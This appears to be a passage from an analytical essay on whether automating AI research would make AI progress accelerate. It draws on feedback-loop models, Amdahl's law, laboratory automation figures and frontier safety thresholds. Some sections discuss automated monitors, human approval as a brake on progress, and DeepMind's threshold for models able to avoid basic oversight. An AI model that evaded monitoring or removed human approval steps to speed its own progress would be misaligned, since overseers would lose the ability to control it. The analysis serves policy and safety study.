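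In the central calculation, the human share shrinks about three and a half times as fast as it needs to, after allowing for the part of the trend that comes from growing computing power. Efficiency improves only just fast enough. Tadepalli also drew all the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of 200,000 draws. Efficiency was the harder of the two conditions to meet in 80 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 per cent as a probability, because the data are too noisy and describe the past.

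The result for the human share is less secure than it looks because it assumes that a task's length is a good guide to whether AI can do it. Choosing which question to study takes researchers little dedicated time, but it may be one of the last things AI learns to do well. Tadepalli's method would count this choice as a short task, and therefore as one AI had already taken over. If short tasks like this are hard to automate, people could remain the main bottleneck for much longer.

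### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues state a more general condition for acceleration that doesn't assume any particular level of automation. They draw AI research as a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. Every arrow has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities along a path from software quality back to the rate of new improvements gives the strength of one feedback loop. If the loops' strengths add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.

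The total has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. At exactly 1, a 1 per cent increase in software quality makes improvements arrive 1 per cent faster, which leaves the percentage growth rate unchanged.

One basic model of AI research has two loops. In the first, existing discoveries directly make further discoveries easier or harder. Past studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put the strength of this loop well below 1, and studies of software have also found that it isn't strong enough on its own. In the second loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements.

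Chan and colleagues' example fits this scheme. The direct loop has a strength of 1 − β, or −0.01, and the loop through AI has a strength of λ, or 1.40. The total is 1.39, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If AI has a share s of the research and σ is 1, the strength of the loop through AI is only 1.40 × s, and the total reaches 1 when s is about 72 per cent.

Acceleration therefore doesn't require full automation, since the loops can add up to more than 1 while people still do some of the work. Full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Suppose AI does all the research, but a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of its algorithms makes it only 0.5 per cent more useful as a researcher. The strength of the loop through AI then halves to 0.70, and the total is 0.69, so progress would slow down. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its connections, so one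 weak connection weakens the whole loop, and removing people strengthens only one of the connections.

The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI improve algorithms, so it could accelerate without AI becoming much more useful in other fields.

Feedback loops outside the laboratory can also speed up progress. More capable AI brings in money, which buys chips and data for training still better systems. AI can also help design chips and, with enough robots, make them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent, with about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and about 80 per cent for expanding chip production. These are rough judgements, and the article explains its reasoning without mathematics. The hardware loops are slower because new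 factories and data centres take years to build, while a laboratory can use better software almost at once.

### How long each round takes

In a growth equation, every small improvement immediately helps produce the next. Taken literally, this means that software quality becomes infinite in a finite time when r is above 1. The doublings in Chan and colleagues' example take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to only about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes quality will actually become infinite, and argues that reaching infinity is also much harder in theory than the equations suggest.

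His argument depends on the *generation time*, the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the successor it helps build. He illustrates it with computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose AI researchers take 2 years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, by which point the researchers would have completed infinitely many doublings.

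Suppose that no round can take less than a month, perhaps because training and testing a new system takes at least that long. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, and each makes a finite improvement, so speed never becomes infinite. This is true even if each improvement is far larger than a doubling. Ord proves that growth to infinity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and that the total improvement from those rounds must have no upper limit.

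He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get that short. A new chipmaking technology can take decades to develop, and a better way of training a model can take months. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Their benefits would soon run out if the model itself never improved.

Progress could still be very fast with a minimum generation time. If computers doubled in speed every month, they would be 4,096 times as fast after a year. Ord's argument therefore counts against an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense of growth to infinity, but much less against years of progress being compressed into months, which is what Chan and colleagues have in mind.

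Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the growth equation under full automation. Under either definition, growth accelerates when r exceeds 1. In Chan and colleagues' example, both versions of r are about 1.39 because β is close to 1. But if λ were 0.5 and β were 0.36, λ/β would still be 1.39 while Ord's r would be 1.14.

Ord finds it quite plausible that the growth rate would rise as AI takes over more of the research, because the generation time would fall from human speed towards machine speed. In that scenario, once AI does all the research and the generation time can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a much faster but steady rate until it approached some limit and levelled off. The acceleration would then mostly happen before full automation and stop soon after it.

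This depends on each round improving AI by the same percentage. If r stayed above 1, a growing AI workforce could make each round's percentage improvement larger than the last, and the growth rate would keep rising even if every round took the same amount of time. Rising growth rates also wouldn't show whether progress was heading towards infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. That is faster than exponential growth, but it would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued forever.

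## What do partly automated laboratories show so far?

If the steps done by humans limit the pace of research, a laboratory could automate most of its coding and still be only modestly faster overall. Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough test of this. The first three rows of the table cover parts of the company's work, and the last row covers all of it.

| Date | Anthropic's figure | What it describes |
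|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | About 52 times | How much faster Claude made one small piece of training code run |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote |
| August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" |
| September 2026 | No sustained twofold acceleration | Effect of AI on the overall pace |

This looks like the pattern Amdahl's law predicts, with very large gains on parts of the work and less than a doubling overall. But it is weak evidence, because the figures measure different things and nobody can calculate one from another. All the figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe.

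The last figure is consistent with research going 1.8 times as fast, or with its speed having doubled for a few weeks. It is even consistent with a lasting doubling, if Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the change came from AI and how much from new staff and chips.

### Large gains on single tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system. The model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

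The finished code ran 52 times as fast as the original. This doesn't mean Claude worked 52 times as fast as a person, so 52 can't be used as m in Amdahl's law. The figure also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training runs. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because both models faced the same test. However, the test suits AI unusually well, since someone has already chosen the goal and a computer can time every attempt.

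Some of Anthropic's other examples do measure working time. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so they didn't save four years on anything the company had planned.

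Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project, on how well a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

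People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Much of a laboratory's work has no reliable score.

### What the code figures count

Anthropic reports that it can trace over 80 per cent of the lines merged into its codebase to Claude. Company leaders have said 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may understate Claude's share, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines came from other programs, not from people.

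In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity but not quality.

Neither figure shows how much time the company saved, since writing code was only part of an engineer's job.

### Who leads the work

The 26 per cent figure comes closer to measuring automation. It uses a scale that Epoch AI proposed in "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" (2026), whose title refers to a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Anthropic calls the steps AL0 to AL5.

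| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up or polishing text | Work much as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
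| AL4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or above. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5, so the work Claude led must have been at AL4 and roughly two-thirds of the total at AL3, where people still make the decisions. Full automation would require AL5 for every task.

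Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. This method could easily miss work that leaves little written trace, such as a senior researcher deciding over lunch to drop a project. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". It also warns that a list of today's human tasks may be a poor guide to full automation, because AI systems doing research might not need to do some of them. For example, they may never have to write a memo summarising their results if they can share what they know in other ways.

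A task at AL4 still waits for a person to approve it, but a laboratory can shorten such waits by giving people less to check. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, one automated monitor screens each action before the agent takes it. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. If people had to read all 100,000, monitoring would probably be a serious bottleneck. Anthropic has avoided this by relying on automated monitors, so its speed depends partly on how far it can trust them.

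### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post titled "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system's work and still set the research priorities.

Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. That share doesn't measure how much time people spent helping or how long the agents waited. An agent that stops at 6 p.m. with a question that takes one minute to answer may wait until 9 a.m. for a reply. The project would then lose 15 hours, though a record of human working time would show only one minute.

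### Where the work piles up

Studies of software development can show what happens when one stage speeds up and the others don't. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests among 802 developers had reached 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that someone usually has to review before it takes effect. Twice as many proposals take about twice as much time to review, unless the proposals get smaller or reviewing gets faster.

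Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

Amdahl's law could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as fast, coding would originally have taken about 36 per cent of the time needed to make a release. That share is believable, but the calculation uses the highest estimate for coding and assumes nothing else changed. The downloads also suggest that the extra software was less useful than what people were already making, or that users had no time for more of it. A laboratory could have a similar problem if its AI systems ran many more experiments but most of them were on questions that hardly mattered.

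At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as staff have produced more code. Staff have also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes at Anthropic before they take effect. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs caught by humans the reviewer would miss, so it can't show whether the reviewer could replace human reviewers.

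### Open-ended research

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies under the title *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

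In both cases, the agents had working code and finished experiments but didn't produce research that experts would accept. This shows how a laboratory could automate all of its engineering and still need people, though two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail to produce acceptable research.

Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, judged the model's proposal better than the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

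These were moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of them. Researchers usually can't tell at the time which kind of moment they are in. If they always followed Claude's advice, they would avoid some mistakes but also lose many of their good decisions, so they would still need judgement to decide when to follow it.

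AI models also still struggle with hard debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when people have 8 to 40 hours. Optimisation problems come with a number to improve, while someone debugging a failed experiment may not know what a correct result would look like.

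### How much faster do researchers think they are?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The question sensibly covered only projects they would have been doing anyway, which excluded extra work like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about 4 times as much, but Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

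There are good reasons to doubt staff surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, which relied on a different survey, and thought that survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

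Even an accurate figure of 4 times would not mean that research was going 4 times as fast, because labour is only one of its inputs. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times as fast, which needn't make research go five times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose labour also accounts for a third of the cost of research, and computing for the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, making labour 4 times as productive makes research about 1.6 times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.5, research becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about their own productivity even if research as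 a whole has not doubled in speed.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

A laboratory could work much faster than before without its acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to that point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI software adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a full point takes a gain of about 15 per cent. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. Research effort then has to grow at least as fast as software efficiency to keep progress from slowing, so each point on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. If Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did, the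 company would be at the threshold.

For comparison, the economists look at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Evidence from the time of the earlier model didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. If their productivity then rose fourfold, as the Anthropic poll suggests, the average gain was about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

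The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, as in METR's survey, it is only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Even the fourfold figure falls to about 3 per cent per point if labour accounts for only a third of research. These adjustments suggest that the feedback loop has, on average, been well below the threshold since early 2025.

The recent gain per point could be higher than that average. If AI had made no difference over the first 8 of the 16 points and produced the whole fourfold gain over the last 8, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. There is no evidence that the change was this abrupt, but Cunningham and colleagues think each point has become more valuable for research.

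The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year, but they also list a more recent estimate of a tenfold increase a year, which covers more of the work that goes into a model. If the more recent estimate were right and research effort had still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent figure would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

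Faster growth in research effort could raise the threshold instead. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than the economists assumed, without a matching rise in software efficiency, r would be lower and each point on the index would have to contribute more to meet the threshold.

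Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably bringing them closer. This trend seems well supported, but how far the gains are from the threshold is very uncertain, because Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much a more capable model adds to research.

### Why research hasn't doubled in speed

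One explanation is that people are the bottleneck. The evidence for this is fairly direct, since Anthropic has seen code wait for human reviewers and OpenAI's agents often need help. Kirgis and colleagues' case studies also suggest that people can't yet leave the remaining decisions to AI. None of this shows how much faster a laboratory would be without those delays.

A shortage of computing power could produce the same overall result. If experiments already use all of a laboratory's chips, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. AI agents also need chips, so OpenAI's 100-fold increase may have left less computing power for experiments. Anthropic's surplus of ideas fits either explanation, because the company doesn't make clear whether it lacks the people or the chips to pursue them.

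The gains may also take time to appear. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February. Because training runs are long, much of what it contributed over the summer has probably not reached a finished model. Companies also need time to reorganise now that code is quicker to produce, as Anthropic has begun to do by automating part of its review.

AI may also be offsetting a slowdown in progress, a possibility the Institute for Progress raised for full automation. If so, comparing this year's progress with last year's would understate AI's contribution. The right comparison would be with the progress the same laboratory would have made this year without AI, which nobody can observe.

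Human bottlenecks do slow research, but the figures don't show that they are the main reason the overall speedup is modest. If labour is only about a third of research, limited computing power could account for most of the gap by itself. The best reason not to treat September's figure as a lasting limit is that most of the rise in Claude-led work came in the six months before it, so the full effect may not have appeared yet.

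Laboratories could find out more by randomly varying how much labour and computing power each research team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected a large gain from more researchers but little from more chips, that would be evidence that human labour is the bottleneck. The reverse would suggest that replacing the last researchers with AI would achieve much less.

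## Where does the dividing line really lie?

When a laboratory counts as fully automated depends on the criterion used. The usual definition requires both that AI does every research task and that no step waits for a human, but a laboratory could meet one condition without the other. Some writers focus less on who does the work than on how fast progress is, or on whether it keeps accelerating without outside help.

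| Possible dividing line | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the last human task | A laboratory that could carry on without any researchers | Very large speedups while people still do a little of the work |
| No step waits for a human | The end of the cap that people put on the pace | Limits from chips and training time |
| Progress reaches a set multiple of its former pace | Large effects on progress | An automated laboratory with too few chips to go faster |
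| Acceleration becomes self-sustaining | Feedback strong enough to keep raising the pace | A large jump in speed that happens only once |

Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, but the law requires an official to sign off on each training run. Work still waits for a person. In another laboratory, a senior scientist suggests new directions every month, and the AI systems use her suggestions if they arrive in time. She still does some of the research, but nothing waits for her, so her laboratory could easily be faster.

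Drawing the line at a set multiple of the former pace of research, such as double, has the advantage of measuring results. But a laboratory could reach that pace by buying far more chips, so someone has to work out how much of the gain came from AI. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory could also double its pace while people still did up to half of the original work. A laboratory with no human researchers might never double its pace if it had too few chips.

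Self-sustaining acceleration is closest to what people mean by an intelligence explosion, but it would be hard to observe. In the earlier calculation, it began once AI's share of research passed about 72 per cent. At 80 per cent, if one doubling of software quality took 4.5 months, the next would take only about 10 days less. Nobody could detect that difference in noisy benchmark scores, especially while the laboratory was also buying chips. Using self-sustaining acceleration as the dividing line would also exclude one-time jumps in speed. A laboratory that became 20 times as fast and stayed at that pace would do 20 years' research in a year without meeting this criterion.

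The two reasons for treating full automation as different in kind therefore put the dividing line in different places. People stop limiting the pace of research when no step has to wait for them, while progress feeds on itself once the feedback is strong enough. Neither point has to fall at the moment when AI takes over the last human task.

### Watching the work and holding it up

Suppose a research cycle lasts 100 days, including the time a person takes to approve the result before the next cycle can begin. If approval takes 1 day, the cycle would still last a day even if AI did the other 99 days' work instantly, so the laboratory could go at most 100 times as fast as it does today. If approval takes 10 days, the limit is 10 times.

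Now suppose the same person spends the same number of hours reading a sample of the results after the next cycle has begun. The laboratory has the same staff working the same hours, but each cycle can now start without approval, so the cap on the speed of research is gone.

The table shows how much faster than today the laboratory would work if AI did everything except the approval, at either 20 or 1,000 times the current speed. A 20-fold speedup is at the upper end of guesses for an automated laboratory with a limited supply of chips.

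| What the person does | Other work 20 times as fast | Other work 1,000 times as fast | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every result, taking 10 days | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Approves every result, taking 1 day | 17 | 91 | 100 |
| Reads samples afterwards | about 20 | about 1,000 | none |

If chips already limit the laboratory to 20 times its former pace, a one-day approval slows it only a little, while a ten-day approval cuts its speed by about two-thirds.

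Sampling avoids the slowdown that comes from requiring people to approve everything, but people see a smaller share of the work as it speeds up. If reviewers could just manage to read every result at today's pace, they could read only one in 20 at 20 times the pace, and one in 1,000 at 1,000 times. Anthropic already has automated monitors do most of this reading.

Ten times as many people giving approvals could handle ten times as many projects, but they couldn't shorten a chain in which each AI system needs approval before it helps build the next.

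It also matters whether research continues when nobody acts. Research that needs a person's approval stops if that person falls ill, whereas research that the person can only switch off continues. Both arrangements keep "a human in the loop", so that phrase doesn't distinguish between them.

A person can also hold up the work without understanding it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that definition, a manager who approves everything unread provides no oversight, even though the work waits for his approval. Someone who reads samples carefully and can order a halt provides some oversight without delaying anything. Chan and colleagues also warn that people may lose that understanding once they stop doing the hands-on work. Their approvals would then take longer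 or be less informed.

### A human step as a brake

A mandatory human step limits the pace of research, so a laboratory or a government could require one deliberately. The step need not apply to every experiment. Suppose a company builds a new generation of its AI every 26 weeks, and a board takes one of those weeks to approve each generation before that generation can work on the next. However quickly AI did the rest of the work, new generations could arrive at most 26 times as often as they do now.

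Such a rule would also set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's argument rules out growth to infinity in finite time. But it wouldn't limit how much each round achieves. Very fast AI researchers could do years of work in a single week, and the board would then have to judge a much larger change each time.

A rule could instead limit the improvement itself. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase each month, and enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest that governments consider limiting how far capabilities can rise within a given period. These rules would require a good measure of capability, whereas a mandatory signature requires only a record of who signed and when.

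*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls thorough human review a final backstop, but adds that it would slow development substantially by "capping machine speed at human speed". It also warns that competition between states can make safeguards a lower priority. A state that feared losing a race would therefore be tempted to drop the review to avoid the delay, so humans might not keep slowing development for long.

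Their phrase is accurate only for very thorough review. If people need as long to check the work as they once needed to do it, research goes no faster than before. If they need only one day to approve work that once took them 100, the requirement is much less restrictive, which might make it easier for a laboratory facing competition to keep. It would also do much less to slow an intelligence explosion, since a laboratory going 100 times as fast could do a century's research in a year.

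Hendrycks and his co-authors define intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research, yet they include human review among the measures that a recursion project could adopt. It is therefore unclear whether their definition covers a project in which AI does all the research but people must approve it.

Removing a human step can change the pace abruptly. If the laboratory in the table dropped its ten-day approval, it would go from 6.9 to about 20 times today's pace at the next cycle, without any advance in AI. It could slow down just as quickly by restoring the approval, if people still understood enough to carry it out.

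### The milestones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* defines its milestones by what AI can do, then estimates how much each would speed up progress. The superhuman coder takes over only the coding, while the superhuman AI researcher takes over all the cognitive work of AI research. The superintelligent AI researcher does that work far better than any person.

| Milestone | Pace compared with no AI help | Gain over the previous row |
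|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 5-fold |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 5-fold |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 10-fold |
| AI far beyond people at everything | 2,000 times | 8-fold |

Automation goes from partial to full between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters expect this step to multiply the speed of progress by 5, the same gain they expect from everything up to and including the superhuman coder. They expect improvements in the AI researchers alone to bring a further 80-fold gain after people have stopped doing any of the research.

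These multipliers are estimates, so they can't show that research would follow this path. But even *AI 2027*, one of the best-known forecasts of an intelligence explosion, doesn't place most of the speedup at the point where AI takes over the last human task.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies have had to choose thresholds for their safety policies, which set out what they will do when their models become capable of severe harm. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

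Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two ways to meet its threshold for AI research. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of 5. This criterion concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic could meet it while still employing all its researchers.

The other way is for AI progress to go twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, or for Anthropic to expect this. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration. Readers of an earlier version could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

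If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, software research would have to go more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Software research would therefore have to go three times as fast.

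*AI 2027* measures only algorithmic progress, so its multipliers aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's example, a superhuman coder that sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 5 would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 3.

Anthropic's baseline is also the progress it would have made without AI, which nobody can observe.

An earlier version of the policy, from March 2025, had separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a complete rewrite two weeks later. A threshold that looks precise on paper can therefore leave a range of models that nobody can confidently place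 on either side of it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept as a sign of this either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

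At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during a model's development, whether or not it plans to release the model. However, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that this version of the framework didn't specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model.

Google DeepMind also distinguishes acceleration from automation. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached one critical level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reached another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. The current version, published in April 2026, places a level below its critical levels for AI research. A model reaches this lower level when it is so good at understanding its situation and avoiding basic oversight that, without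 further precautions, the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

A model could reach that lower level without automating much research or speeding it up. Google DeepMind treats loss of control as a danger that can begin before full automation. Focusing only on the last task left to humans would miss this.

| Source | Evidence from the tasks AI can do | Evidence from the pace of progress |
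|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Coding, then all AI research | Estimates of 5 and 25 times for these milestones |
| Anthropic | Could replace its whole research staff | Twice the pace expected without AI |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation in a fifth of the time |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 levels | Could automate any of its AI research teams | Substantially faster than the historical rate |

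All three companies use both kinds of evidence, and none requires both. This is sensible, since a company may be able to test a model's abilities before it sees any change in pace, while an unexpected acceleration may reveal abilities that its tests missed. But two laboratories could then cross the same threshold in very different conditions. One might have, but not use, AI that could replace every researcher, while the other still relied on people for a fifth of the work and was already progressing twice as fast as before.

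None of these thresholds depends on whether research has to wait for people, and none directly tests for self-sustaining acceleration, although OpenAI describes its Critical level as recursive self-improvement. A fivefold speedup that lasted several months could still be a one-time jump.

### What outsiders could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues take a different approach. They propose 14 measures that companies, governments and independent researchers could track, and recommend using them in combination because no single one is reliable. Most of those that bear on the extent of automation concern the tasks AI does or the resources a company devotes to it:

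| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which tasks AI could take over | Tests are tidier than real research |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences choices such as launching a training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | It can't record thinking away from the screen |
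| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | Numbers can rise even as automation spreads |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Chip prices and pay also affect it |
| List of actions AI may take | Where human approval is mandatory | Written rules may differ from practice |

The number of researchers a company employs is an especially poor guide to how close it is to full automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. A company might therefore keep hiring while some human tasks, such as setting the direction of research, still slow down the rest, and it could employ the most researchers shortly before it stops needing them.

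One proposed measure of pace is how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed score on a test. This would detect a sustained acceleration but not identify its cause, since better data or larger training runs can also improve efficiency. It also wouldn't show whether the best achievable score was rising.

The list of permissions comes closest to showing whether work waits for people. It would record which actions AI systems can take alone and which need different levels of human approval or review. A change from "approve first" to "review later" would appear on the list at once, even if staff numbers and benchmark scores stayed the same. But the list wouldn't show how long approvals took.

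None of the 14 measures records how long AI systems spend waiting for people. A laboratory could measure this by logging when an agent asks for a decision and when it receives one, then calculating what fraction of each project's total time was spent waiting. By Amdahl's law, removing every wait would make a project about 11 per cent faster if waiting took up a tenth of its time, and 10 times as fast if waiting took up nine-tenths. That fraction would be a better guide to the effect of removing people than the share of code that AI writes.

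Collecting these figures wouldn't settle when to act on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan, Padarath and colleagues give no clear cut-off for when automation becomes excessive. Anthropic publishes figures on AI's role in its research and on its ability to oversee its agents, but it hasn't said what levels would lead it to limit automation.

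### A point, a band or a slope?

The evidence mostly points to gradual change as AI becomes more capable. *AI 2027* depicts large gains both before and after full automation, and the companies use several levels or accept several kinds of evidence. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for everything from research that people do almost entirely to research that AI does alone. The companies' thresholds of two and five times the old pace are useful because a policy needs a number, but there is no abrupt change in the mathematics at either.

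Self-sustaining acceleration has a mathematical threshold, but in practice it is a range. Different estimates of how hard research is becoming put the threshold anywhere from automating about half of research to automating nearly all of it, and some imply that even full automation wouldn't be enough. A laboratory could enter this range well before AI took over the last human task, and it probably wouldn't know exactly when the acceleration had begun.

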